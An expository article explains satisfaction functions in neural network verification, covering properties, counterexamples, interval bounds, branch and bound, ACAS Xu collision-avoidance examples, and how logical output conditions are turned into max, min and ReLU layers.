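# Satisfaction functions in neural network verification: testing membership in an output set by the sign of one number

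## What does a neural network verifier check?

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that tries to prove that a trained neural network meets some requirement on every input of a given kind, including untested ones. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a requirement and searches for either a proof that the network meets the requirement or an input that breaks it. A satisfaction function is one way of stating the requirement, as a single number whose sign indicates whether the network's output is acceptable.

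Neural network verification grew out of program verification, where the ideal is to prove that a program computes exactly the function it should. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls this ideal unrealistic for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. People can still write down partial requirements, for example that a photograph should keep its label when it gets slightly brighter, or that a robot should not turn right when there is a wall on its right. A network can meet all of the listed requirements and still perform its task badly.

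### Networks as functions and as graphs

A verifier treats a network as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers, built by chaining simpler functions. Some of these are affine maps, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add up the results and add a constant. The others are non-linear. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Non-linear functions like this, applied to one number at a time, are called activations. Another non-linear function, max pooling, returns the largest of a group of numbers. Albarghouthi's smallest example combines one affine step, $2x + 1$, with one ReLU to give $\max(0, 2x + 1)$. The non-linear steps make verification hard, because without them the whole chain would reduce to a single affine map, which is routine to check.

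A neural network is also a computational graph. Each node performs one operation, and arrows carry results from node to node. No path leads back to its starting node, so a computer can evaluate the nodes in any order that puts each one after the nodes that feed it. The nodes don't have to form layers, and an engineer can attach more nodes to the outputs to make a larger network.

### Properties and counterexamples

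A property is a pair of sets. The input set contains the inputs that the requirement covers, and the output set contains the outputs it allows. A network satisfies the property if every input in the input set gives an output in the output set. An input in the input set whose output falls outside the output set is a counterexample. Albarghouthi illustrates this with the function $x + 1$, where inputs are at most 0.1 and outputs must be at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so it is a counterexample and the property fails.

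Many tools work with the complement of the output set, the unsafe set, which contains every forbidden output. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, define a network as safe when none of the outputs it can reach are in the unsafe set. They call those reachable outputs the network's "output set", whereas the output set of a property contains the outputs that the property allows. Specification files in the annual competition of verification tools also describe violations of a property, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool therefore returns "sat" when it has found a counterexample, and "unsat" means that the property holds.

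The most studied property is local robustness, which concerns whether small changes to a correctly labeled input can change its label. If the input is a picture of a handwritten 7, for example, each pixel value may move by at most some small amount $\delta$. The input set is then a box around the picture, and the output set contains every output for which the label is still 7. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, ran such checks around five points with five values of $\delta$. For one of these points, their verifier found label-changing inputs for $\delta$ of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none exist for 0.025 and 0.01, so the robust radius is between 0.025 and 0.05.

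Those five points were inputs to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up manoeuvres in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so engineers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network applies. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers pick the highest.

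One of the ten properties in *Reluplex* covers a distant, slow intruder, at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at at least 1,145 feet per second. In that situation, the "clear of conflict" advisory must not have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five options. Katz and colleagues tested this property on 36 networks and found counterexamples for 35 of them. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn in all 36 cases. The paper reports that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, so the property was too strict. A counterexample to a different property did reveal a real disagreement with the lookup table, which simulations had also shown and the engineers planned to remove by retraining. A verifier can determine whether a property holds, but people have to decide whether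 it is the right property, and Albarghouthi agrees with those who consider this the harder task.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

Before neural networks were introduced, certification of the collision avoidance logic included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for networks because their inputs vary continuously, so any finite set of tests leaves untested inputs on which a network could fail.

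The 2026 competition offers a little evidence of how much this matters in practice. One entrant, SobolBox, spreads sample points evenly over the input set, improves the most promising ones by numerical optimisation, and returns "unsat" without proof if the extreme outputs it found stay clear of the unsafe set. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, it found 42 of the 47 counterexamples that the best tools found and gave no wrong answers. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, the organisers marked two of its 21 answers wrong. Both benchmarks have only five inputs, and sampling works best with so few. Another benchmark contains counterexamples deliberately placed where standard gradient-based search has trouble finding them.

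### Soundness, completeness and bounds

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine. It is complete if, for any network, it finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

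Katz and colleagues prove that complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even for simple properties, by showing how to build a network that encodes an arbitrary logical formula. Each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero). Once every ReLU is fixed in one state, the network is affine and the check is easy. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which is too many to enumerate when $n$ is 300. Good verifiers use bounds to avoid checking most combinations individually.

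Bounds are two numbers that the output is guaranteed to lie between for every input in some range. The simplest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Xiang and colleagues give the rule for a layer. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum comes from using the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight, and the highest comes from using the opposite ends. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to these two values gives the bounds on its output.

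Here is the calculation for a network with two hidden neurons,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + 0.5,$$

with $x$ between 0 and 2 and the requirement that $y$ never be negative. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2. For the second, $x - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, so after the ReLU the range is 0 to 1. The lowest conceivable output is therefore $0 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, and the highest is $2 - 0 + 0.5 = 2.5$.

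A lower bound of zero or more would have proved the property, and an upper bound below zero would have made every input a counterexample. These bounds do neither. Yet the property is true: the real output runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Interval arithmetic arrived at −0.5 by combining a first neuron at 0, which needs $x = 0$, with a second neuron at 1, which needs $x = 2$. It keeps a range for each neuron and forgets that both depend on the same $x$. So the method is sound but incomplete. (Tighter methods, which track linear relationships between neurons, lose less.)

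Cutting the input range in half repairs the example:

| Range of $x$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on $y$ | True range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both halves now have a positive lower bound, and together they cover every input, so this is a proof.

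Branch and bound applies this trick systematically. The algorithm keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the whole input set. It takes a box from the list and computes bounds on it. If the lower bound is non-negative, it discards the box. If the upper bound is negative, it stops, since any point in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the box and puts the pieces back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds. Xiang and colleagues show that, for a given network, the width of the interval bounds is at most a constant times the width of the box, so splitting eventually tightens the bounds. By splitting only where the requirement was still in doubt, they needed about 3 to 7 per cent of the computation of an earlier method. Boetius and colleagues describe interval arithmetic with repeated halving as complete. That is nearly right, but the algorithm can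 run forever when the true minimum is exactly zero. For example, if a network subtracts a neuron from an identical copy of itself, the output is always zero, but on a box where the neuron varies by $w$ the bounds are $-w$ and $w$, however small the box. Halving the input box is impractical for images, which have thousands of inputs, so strong verifiers split on whether a hidden ReLU is on or off.

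Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017, when Reluplex took 394,517 seconds to prove one ACAS Xu property on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, though on much better hardware. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools combine branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors. Larger networks are still hard to verify. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the winning tool hit a 1,000-second limit in 2,994 of 60,000 checks.

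Soundness is also hard to guarantee in practice, because the theory uses real numbers and computers round. Katz and colleagues say that their floating-point implementation does not guarantee it. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both be correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly, but the tool still gets full points if the output misses by no more than 0.0001, and the organisers do not penalise a tool that answered "unsat". Two contradictory answers can therefore still both score, and Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, also returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

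### One box in, one number out

In the two-neuron example, the inputs formed a box, the output was one number, and the question was whether that number could drop below zero. Bounding algorithms work well on problems of this form, but checking the output sets that people care about is usually not such a problem.

For a classifier with ten classes, robustness requires the correct class to score higher than each of the other nine. Bounding each score separately may be useless here, because two scores can have overlapping ranges even when one exceeds the other at every input. The verifier therefore needs to bound the difference between the correct class's score and each other score. This is tedious but workable, since it can handle the nine differences one at a time.

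The ACAS Xu rule is harder to verify. Clear of conflict avoids being the worst option if *at least one* of the other four scores is as high. That score might be strong left's in one part of the input set and weak right's in another, so the property can hold even if none of the four comparisons holds throughout the set. Proving the comparisons separately will therefore not work. Other properties combine "and" with "or". One requires either clear of conflict or weak left to have the lowest score, which is an "or" of two conditions, each an "and" of four comparisons. An object-detection benchmark in the 2026 competition requires at least one of the network's 845 predicted boxes to still show the right object with enough confidence.

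The competition's file format can express such combinations of "and" and "or", and each tool handles them in its own way. Some benchmark authors had already worked around the format's limits. One benchmark on electrical power grids had a requirement involving sines and cosines, which the specification language of the time could not express. Its authors added nodes after the network's outputs to calculate each constraint violation, so the specification only had to limit how large those violations could be.

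## What is a satisfaction function, and why is the sign of one number enough?

The power-grid benchmark's extra nodes calculated the size of each constraint violation. A satisfaction function goes a step further and reduces the whole output set to one number. The definition comes from Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. For a property with output set $\mathcal{Y}$, a function $f_{\mathrm{Sat}}$ from output vectors to real numbers is a satisfaction function if, for every output $y$,

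$$y \in \mathcal{Y} \iff f_{\mathrm{Sat}}(y) \ge 0.$$

A satisfaction function gives allowed outputs zero or a positive number and forbidden outputs a negative one. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires the clear-of-conflict score $y_1$ to be at most 1500 when the intruder is distant and slow. A satisfaction function for this property is $1500 - y_1$. A score of 1400 gives 100, and a score of 1600 gives −100.

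*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) uses $\max(y_2, \dots, y_5) - y_1$ for the rule that clear of conflict must not be the worst of the five options. This is the highest of the other four scores minus the clear-of-conflict score, and it is negative only when clear of conflict scores higher than all the others. A verifier could not prove this rule one comparison at a time, but it can use the maximum because any of the four scores may be the highest.

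Both directions of the "if and only if" are necessary. With only the left-to-right direction, a function that always returns 0 would qualify, and showing that it never goes negative would prove nothing about the network. A function that always returns −1 would satisfy the other direction alone, and every input would then look like a counterexample.

The definition depends on neither the network nor the input set, so an engineer can write the function once and use it for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. But the function's sign doesn't show whether the requirement applies to a given input. When an intruder is close, "clear of conflict" may well deserve the worst score, and the function is then negative although nothing is wrong. The engineer therefore has to give the verifier the input set separately, as the range of inputs to consider.

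### From "every input" to a minimum

A network satisfies a property if $\mathrm{net}(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$ for every $x$ in the input set $\mathcal{X}$. By the definition, this is the same as $f_{\mathrm{Sat}}(\mathrm{net}(x)) \ge 0$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$. And a collection of numbers is non-negative throughout exactly when its smallest member is non-negative. So the property holds if and only if

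$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f_{\mathrm{Sat}}(\mathrm{net}(x)) \ge 0.$$

Boetius and colleagues state this as a proposition and call the minimisation the verification problem. Each step of the reduction is an equivalence, so the network satisfies the property exactly when the minimum is non-negative. If the minimum is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

The argument assumes that a smallest value exists. It does whenever the function is continuous, as ReLU networks are, and the input set is a closed box of finite size. The ACAS Xu rules put no upper limit on the intruder's distance, but the networks accept only a finite range of inputs, so the box is still finite. Even without a minimum, the test works with the greatest lower bound. For example, if the satisfaction value were $e^{-x}$ over all positive $x$, it would get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. The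 greatest lower bound would be zero, so the property would hold even though no input attains that bound.

The minimum of the satisfaction function over the inputs replaces infinitely many conditions with one number, which a verifier can bound from below and above. If the lower bound is zero or more, the property is proved. The function's value at any input is an upper bound on the minimum, and if that value is negative, the input is a counterexample. The verifier therefore doesn't have to find the exact minimum. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows how this simplifies branch and bound. The general algorithm starts with no upper bound and narrows the gap between the bounds until it is tiny, but for verification it can start with an upper bound of zero and stop at the first negative value. When Boetius and colleagues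 modified a verifier to find the exact minimum, repairing their larger networks usually took longer than with a version that stopped at the first counterexample.

### How the idea developed

Bunel and colleagues wanted to compare seemingly dissimilar verifiers, including Reluplex. They converted every problem to a canonical form, which consists of a network with a single output, a bounded input set, and the question of whether the output can become negative. If the property is a linear inequality $c^{\mathsf T} y \ge b$, they add a layer with weights $c$ and constant $-b$, so the new output is $c^{\mathsf T} y - b$.

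Their toy example has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and the output

$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2),$$

which must stay above −5. The extra layer turns this into $y + 5$. At most one of the two neurons is on at a time, so $y$ is really $-|x_1 + x_2|$. It never falls below −4, and the minimum of the new output is 1. Interval arithmetic allows both neurons to be 4 at once and arrives at a lower bound of $-8 + 5 = -3$, so it can't prove the property without splitting. The canonical form changes the question's shape and leaves its difficulty alone, as Bunel and colleagues themselves point out.

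The canonical form gave them a single procedure for complicated properties. They express "and" and "or" with max-pooling layers, whereas earlier work had split such properties into separate queries. The form also let them describe Reluplex and a similar tool as versions of branch and bound, and then recombine the parts. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex solved 79.26 per cent within two hours each, and their best method solved 98.40 per cent within one hour each. By removing components one at a time, they found that most of the improvement came from tighter bounds and better choices of where to split. The canonical form made those comparisons possible, but it didn't cause the speed-up.

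Other verifier designers adopted the canonical form, including De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. They improve how the verifier bounds the network's one output and how it chooses where to split, which together cut average verification times by factors of up to 50 on robustness properties. Their formal statement of the canonical form requires only that an allowed output give a non-negative value, so a function that always returns 0 would satisfy it. The layers that Bunel and colleagues construct also give a negative value for every disallowed output, so only the wording has this gap.

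The name "satisfaction function" comes from *SpecRepair*, a tool that modifies networks until they meet their specification. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues wanted to find counterexamples quickly by running a general-purpose optimiser on the function and looking for values below zero. Such an optimiser only needs to evaluate the function, so the function doesn't have to consist of network layers. Each of their constraints has the form $g(y) \ge 0$, where $g$ can be any computable function of the outputs, linear or not. They use $g$ as the constraint's satisfaction function and combine the functions of several constraints by taking minima and maxima.

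In *SpecRepair*, the complete function takes the network's input and includes the network itself. Its general formula takes the smallest value over several properties without checking whether the input is in each property's input set, so an input could look like a counterexample to a property that doesn't apply to it. The paper's theorem avoids this by treating one property at a time. The network violates that property exactly when some input in the property's input set gives a negative value.

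The 2023 definition replaced this recipe with a requirement on the function's sign. Any function with the right sign qualifies, however it is built, and the network is not part of it. This let Boetius and colleagues prove results about whole classes of functions. For example, the satisfaction value may be a linear function of the input, as it is when a linear regression model has to stay above a fixed limit. A linear function over a box reaches its minimum at a corner, so checking the corners verifies the model. For a model with one input, that means evaluating two points per property.

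Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, reintroduced the extra layers. Their satisfaction function is itself a neural network, called $\mathrm{net}_{\mathrm{Sat}}$ in this kind of work and the test network here. Its designer chooses the weights, rather than training them, so that it describes the output set exactly. Unlike the layers in the canonical form, the test network is a separate component that can be specified before choosing a network to test, and it can receive that network's inputs as well as its outputs. It can therefore express requirements such as that two outputs differ by no more than some multiple of the difference between their inputs. The paper shows that such requirements can take this form, but it contains no experiments and does not establish how fast verifiers can prove them.

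### One output set, many satisfaction functions

The definition fixes only the sign, so every output set has many satisfaction functions. Here are four for a network with a single output $y$ that must be at least 3:

| Output $y$ | $y - 3$ | $10(y - 3)$ | +1 if allowed, −1 if not | Minus the distance to the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −20 | −1 | −2 |
| 2.9 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
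| 3.2 | 0.2 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | +1 | 0 |

If a network's outputs range from 3.2 to 5, the four minima are 0.2, 2, 1 and 0. All are non-negative, so the property holds. If the outputs range from 2.9 to 5, the minima are −0.1, −1, −1 and −0.1. All are negative, so the property fails. More generally, if a function keeps negative numbers negative and non-negative numbers non-negative, applying it to a satisfaction function gives another satisfaction function. Every set has a satisfaction function, because the +1/−1 version always exists, so the useful question is whether network layers can compute one.

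Many methods of searching for counterexamples follow the function's slope downhill, so the choice among the four functions matters a great deal. The function $y - 3$ has slope 1 everywhere. Multiplying it by ten makes it steeper but doesn't change the downhill direction. The +1/−1 function is flat except for the jump at 3, so its slope gives no direction. Minus the distance has a useful slope at forbidden outputs but is flat over the allowed set. Most searches start from an allowed output, so this function gives them no direction until they have already found a counterexample.

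A network can also flatten a satisfaction function that has a nonzero slope with respect to the outputs. In one of Boetius and colleagues' examples, the function is $y_1 + y_2 - 1$, which increases with either output. But both outputs come from ReLUs, and in a large region both ReLUs are off. The function equals −1 throughout that region, so its slope is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the weights.

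Small changes to a formula can move it from one of these cases to another, or out of the definition, as two formulas in the appendix to the same paper illustrate. For robustness with correct class $c$, the printed function is the minimum of $y_c - y_i$ over all classes $i$, including $c$. The term for $i = c$ is always zero, so the minimum can never be positive. If the correct class scores 5 and the others score 3 and 2, the function gives 0, whereas leaving out the correct class would give 2. The printed function is still a valid satisfaction function, but its value no longer distinguishes outputs that narrowly satisfy the property from those that satisfy it by a wide margin.

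For the ACAS Xu rule, the printed function is the maximum of $y_i - y_1$ over all five scores, including $y_1$ itself. The term $y_1 - y_1$ is always zero, so the maximum is never negative and every network passes. This is presumably a slip of notation, because Bauer-Marquart and colleagues leave that term out and the explanation next to the printed formula describes the intended rule correctly. But no verifier could detect the mistake, because the formula is a valid test for a different, useless property.

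### When the margin means something

The margin is the minimum of the satisfaction function over the input set. Bunel and colleagues interpret a positive margin as the amount by which the network satisfies the property. But this amount depends on the function's scale. In the table, multiplying the function by ten raises the same network's margin from 0.2 to 2.

Margins are informative when the units are. If $1500 - y_1$ has a margin of 100, the clear-of-conflict score stays at least 100 below its limit. For a linear function $c^{\mathsf T} y - b$ with a non-negative margin $m$, one can also calculate how much error in the outputs the property would survive. Changing each output by at most $\delta$ changes the value by at most $\delta \sum_i |c_i|$, so the property still holds as long as

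$$\delta \le \frac{m}{\sum_i |c_i|}.$$

If the function is the difference between two scores and its margin is 0.2, each score can be off by 0.1. Multiplying the function by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so this figure, unlike the margin, doesn't depend on the function's scale.

Margins from different networks may not be comparable, because multiplying a classifier's final scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any decision. An output margin also doesn't measure how far the input can move before the result changes. If the output can change by up to 10 for each unit of input, a margin of 0.2 guarantees the result only for input changes smaller than 0.02.

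When a property has several parts, which counterexample looks worst depends partly on the units of each part. Suppose a network has two outputs, which must satisfy $y \ge 3$ and $z \ge 1$, and the satisfaction function is the smaller of $y - 3$ and $z - 1$. An input that gives $y = 2.5$ and $z = 2$ has a value of −0.5, so it looks worse than one that gives $y = 4$ and $z = 0.8$, which has a value of −0.2. If $z$ is measured in units ten times smaller, the second part becomes $10(z - 1)$. The second input's value is then −2, while the first input's is still −0.5, so the second looks worse. Both values are negative with either choice of units, so both inputs remain counterexamples.

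Margins also affect how hard a property is to verify. Bunel and colleagues measured this on small networks, starting from one with 10 inputs, four layers of 25 hidden neurons and a true property with a margin of 1000. Properties with large margins, whether true or false, were easy to settle, and those with small margins were significantly harder. The difficulty depends on how the margin compares with the looseness of the bounds, so the figure of 1000 means little by itself. In the previous section's two-neuron network, the output's true minimum was 0.5 and interval arithmetic gave −0.5, so the bound was loose by 1. The requirement $y \ge 0$ has a margin of 0.5 and needed a split. The weaker requirement $y \ge -0.5$ has a margin of 1, and interval arithmetic proves it without a split because the lower bound on $y + 0.5$ is exactly zero. Multiplying the satisfaction function by ten scales the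 margin and the looseness equally, so a property that needed a split still needs one.

This no longer holds when a tool uses a fixed nonzero threshold. To guard against rounding errors when fitting linear regression models, Boetius and colleagues required satisfaction values of at least 0.01 instead of zero. For the functions in the table, that threshold would mean $y \ge 3.01$ for the first and $y \ge 3.001$ for the second. It would make no difference to the +1/−1 function, and no output could ever meet it for minus the distance. A verifier that stops when its upper and lower bounds are within some fixed tolerance also depends on the function's scale.

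### What zero means

When a satisfaction function equals zero, the output is allowed. Bunel and colleagues use a different convention in their formal search for counterexamples, where they look for an input whose final output is at most zero. If the property is $c^{\mathsf T} y \ge b$, an output equal to the limit is allowed, but it also solves their query and so counts as a violation. In their prose, they describe reaching a negative value and don't say what happens at zero. In their toy example, the query matches the property because the requirement is strict ($y > -5$), so an output of −5 is forbidden.

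A proof under the stricter convention is still valid, since a network whose output never reaches zero also never goes below it. A counterexample, however, may not violate the original property. Running the network on the reported input and checking the outputs against that property shows whether it does, apart from rounding errors.

For classifiers, a value of zero means a tie for the highest score. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues define robustness to mean that the correct class's score equals the highest score, which permits ties. A network that gave every class the same score for every input would therefore count as robust for every label, whereas it would fail everywhere if ties counted as violations.

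With a function like $y - 3$, a trained network is unlikely to have a minimum of exactly zero, and rounding errors are a bigger worry. But minus the distance, and the robustness formula that compares the correct class with itself, equal zero for *every* allowed output. A tool that looks for values of at most zero would then reject the network whose outputs stay between 3.2 and 5, and would report any input as a counterexample.

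## How is a logical condition on the outputs turned into network layers?

To build a satisfaction function for a rule stated in plain language, an engineer first writes the rule as a logical formula. The formula's smallest parts, called atoms, are linear inequalities on the outputs, such as $y_2 \ge y_1$, and they are connected by "and", "or" and "not". Bunel and colleagues showed that affine maps and max pooling are enough to translate any such formula into network layers.

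### From atoms to formulas

As in the canonical form, an atom $c^{\mathsf T} y \ge b$ becomes a single affine unit that computes $c^{\mathsf T} y - b$. For example, the unit for the atom $y_2 \ge y_1$ computes $y_2 - y_1$.

Now suppose that $f$ and $g$ are satisfaction functions for two conditions, A and B. Then "A and B" becomes $\min(f, g)$, and "A or B" becomes $\max(f, g)$. A short argument by cases shows that the signs are right:

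- **Minimum.** If A and B both hold, $f$ and $g$ are both non-negative, and so is the smaller of them. If A or B fails, its function is negative, and the minimum can't be larger than that.
- **Maximum.** If A or B holds, its function is non-negative, and the maximum can't be smaller than that. If both fail, both functions are negative, and so is the larger of them.

The same argument covers any number of conditions. Adding the two functions instead of taking their minimum would not work, because if $f = 5$ and $g = -1$, the sum is 4 even though B fails.

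Max pooling computes the maximum directly. Bunel and colleagues compute the minimum with the identity $\min(f, g) = -\max(-f, -g)$. An "and" of several atoms $c_i^{\mathsf T} y \ge b_i$ therefore becomes an affine layer with weights $-c_i$ and constants $b_i$, followed by a max-pooling unit and a final weight of −1.

Because there is no layer for "not", the engineer moves each "not" inwards until it applies to a single atom, using the rules that "not (A and B)" means "(not A) or (not B)" and "not (A or B)" means "(not A) and (not B)". The negation of $c^{\mathsf T} y \ge b$ is $c^{\mathsf T} y < b$, and its function is $b - c^{\mathsf T} y$. This function is positive when the strict inequality holds, but it is zero when $c^{\mathsf T} y = b$, where the strict inequality fails.

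The rule "if $y_1 \le 1$, then $y_4 \ge 2$" means "not ($y_1 \le 1$), or $y_4 \ge 2$", so its function is $\max(y_1 - 1,\ y_4 - 2)$. An output with $y_1 = 1$ and $y_4 = 0$ breaks the rule, but the function accepts it because $\max(0, -2) = 0$. No continuous function can exclude this output, because outputs with $y_1$ slightly above 1 are allowed and come arbitrarily close to it. Replacing $y_1 - 1$ with $y_1 - 1.001$ makes the function reject every output that breaks the rule, along with some that satisfy it. A proof is therefore still valid, but a counterexample with $y_1$ between 1 and 1.001 may be a false alarm.

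### Why nested formulas need no rewriting

The argument by cases uses only the signs of $f$ and $g$, so $f$ and $g$ can themselves be minima or maxima of other functions. An engineer can therefore translate a nested formula of any depth from the inside out.

Boetius and Leue use a more restricted form, disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of several "ands" of atoms. They point out that any logical formula has an equivalent in this form. Each "and" becomes a minimum, and the satisfaction function is the maximum of these minimums. They apply this to a classifier with an extra class for inputs on which it isn't robust. Two nearby inputs satisfy the property if the classifier assigns the extra class to either of them, or the same ordinary class to both. With $m$ ordinary classes, this is already an "or" of $m + 2$ "ands", so no rewriting is necessary.

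For other formulas, rewriting can be expensive. Suppose ten conditions must all hold, and each has the form "$A_i$ or $B_i$". The nested version has ten maxima and combines their results with nine two-way minima, which makes 19 operations. Disjunctive normal form needs a separate "and" for every way of choosing one atom from each pair. That is 1,024 "ands" of ten atoms each, or 10,239 two-way operations. And the rewritten function returns the same number as the nested one for every output, because minima distribute over maxima:

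$$\min(f, \max(g, h)) = \max(\min(f, g), \min(f, h)).$$

### Maxima and minima from ReLUs

Some tools accept only affine layers and ReLUs. Boetius and Leue build the maximum of two numbers from a single ReLU, writing $[z]^+$ for $\max(z, 0)$:

$$\max(a, b) = [a - b]^+ + b.$$

The maximum takes one ReLU, since $\max(a, b) = [a - b]^+ + b$. If $a$ is at least $b$, the ReLU returns $a - b$, and adding $b$ gives $a$. Otherwise the ReLU returns zero and the result is $b$. The minimum also takes one ReLU, since $\min(a, b) = -\max(-a, -b) = b - [b - a]^+$.

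Absolute values are also maxima, since $|a| = \max(a, -a)$, so a test network can compute the $L_\infty$ norm of a list of numbers, which is the largest of their absolute values. For example, if each output must stay within 0.5 of its target in $(1, 2, 0)$, a satisfaction function is 0.5 minus the $L_\infty$ norm of the differences. The output $(1.3, 1.8, 0.4)$ differs from the targets by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, so the function's value there is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$.

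Absolute values can also replace very long formulas. If the sum of the absolute differences must stay below some limit, an "and" of linear inequalities needs one atom for every combination of signs, or 1,024 atoms for ten outputs. Computing the ten absolute values and adding them checks the same condition with ten ReLUs.

In the formula for the maximum, $b$ has to get around the ReLU unchanged. This is easy in a general computational graph, where an arrow can skip a node, but not in a tool that accepts only a plain sequence of layers. Bunel and colleagues faced this problem because Reluplex didn't support max pooling. They used

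$$\max(a, b) = [a - b]^+ + [b - l]^+ + l,$$

where $l$ is a lower bound on $b$, computed in advance. Since $b - l$ is never negative, the second ReLU leaves it unchanged, and adding $l$ restores $b$.

This requires a second ReLU for each maximum. It also makes the test network depend on the network under test and on the input set, since both affect how low $b$ can go. Reusing one test network for all 45 ACAS Xu networks would require a bound that is valid for all of them. Writing $b$ as $[b]^+ - [-b]^+$ instead is always correct but uses three ReLUs per maximum.

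These identities are exact for real numbers but can fail under rounding. Let $a = -0.001$ and $b = -100{,}000$. Their maximum is −0.001, which indicates a violation. But in 32-bit arithmetic, $a - b$ rounds to exactly 100,000, and adding $b$ gives 0, so the violation is missed. A max-pooling unit avoids this error because it only compares the two numbers.

### Two worked examples

Local robustness with correct class $c$ is an "and" of the atoms $y_c \ge y_i$ for all $i \ne c$, so the satisfaction function is

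$$f_{\mathrm{Sat}}(y) = \min_{i \ne c}\,(y_c - y_i).$$

Suppose there are four classes, class 2 is correct, and the network outputs $(2, 5, 3.5, 1)$. The affine layer subtracts each of the other scores from the score of class 2, which gives 3, 1.5 and 4. The minimum of the first two differences is $1.5 - [1.5 - 3]^+ = 1.5$, and combining it with the remaining difference gives $4 - [4 - 1.5]^+ = 1.5$. The result is positive because class 2 scores 1.5 higher than the next-highest class. If the score of class 2 drops to 3, the differences become 1, −0.5 and 2, and the function gives −0.5 because class 3 now scores higher than class 2.

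These formulas apply when the network's decision is the class with the highest score. ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score, so robustness of advisory $c$ needs the reversed differences, $y_i - y_c$.

The ACAS Xu rule that clear of conflict must not be the worst of the five options is an "or" of four atoms:

$$f_{\mathrm{Sat}}(y) = \max_{i = 2, \dots, 5}\,(y_i - y_1).$$

The table shows the steps of the calculation for two outputs. The scores are in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right.

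| Step | Allowed output | Forbidden output |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | (0.9, 0.4, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3) | (1.5, 0.4, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3) |
| Four differences | −0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −0.6 | −1.1, −0.3, −0.8, −1.2 |
| Maximum of the first pair | $[-0.8]^+ + 0.3 = 0.3$ | $[-0.8]^+ - 0.3 = -0.3$ |
| Maximum of the second pair | $[0.4]^+ - 0.6 = -0.2$ | $[0.4]^+ - 1.2 = -0.8$ |
| Result | $[0.5]^+ - 0.2 = 0.3$ | $[0.5]^+ - 0.8 = -0.3$ |

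In the allowed output, "weak right" scores 0.3 higher than "clear of conflict". In the forbidden output, "clear of conflict" has the highest score by 0.3, which makes it the worst option.

### How large the test network gets

Each two-way maximum or minimum reduces the number of terms by one, so combining $k$ terms takes $k - 1$ operations. Pairing the terms as in a knockout tournament arranges these operations in $\log_2 k$ levels, rounded up, while comparing the terms one after another takes $k - 1$ levels.

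| Property | Atoms | Two-way operations | Levels | ReLUs in a general graph | ReLUs in plain layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict is not the worst | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Clear of conflict or weak left is the best | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Robustness, 10 classes | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
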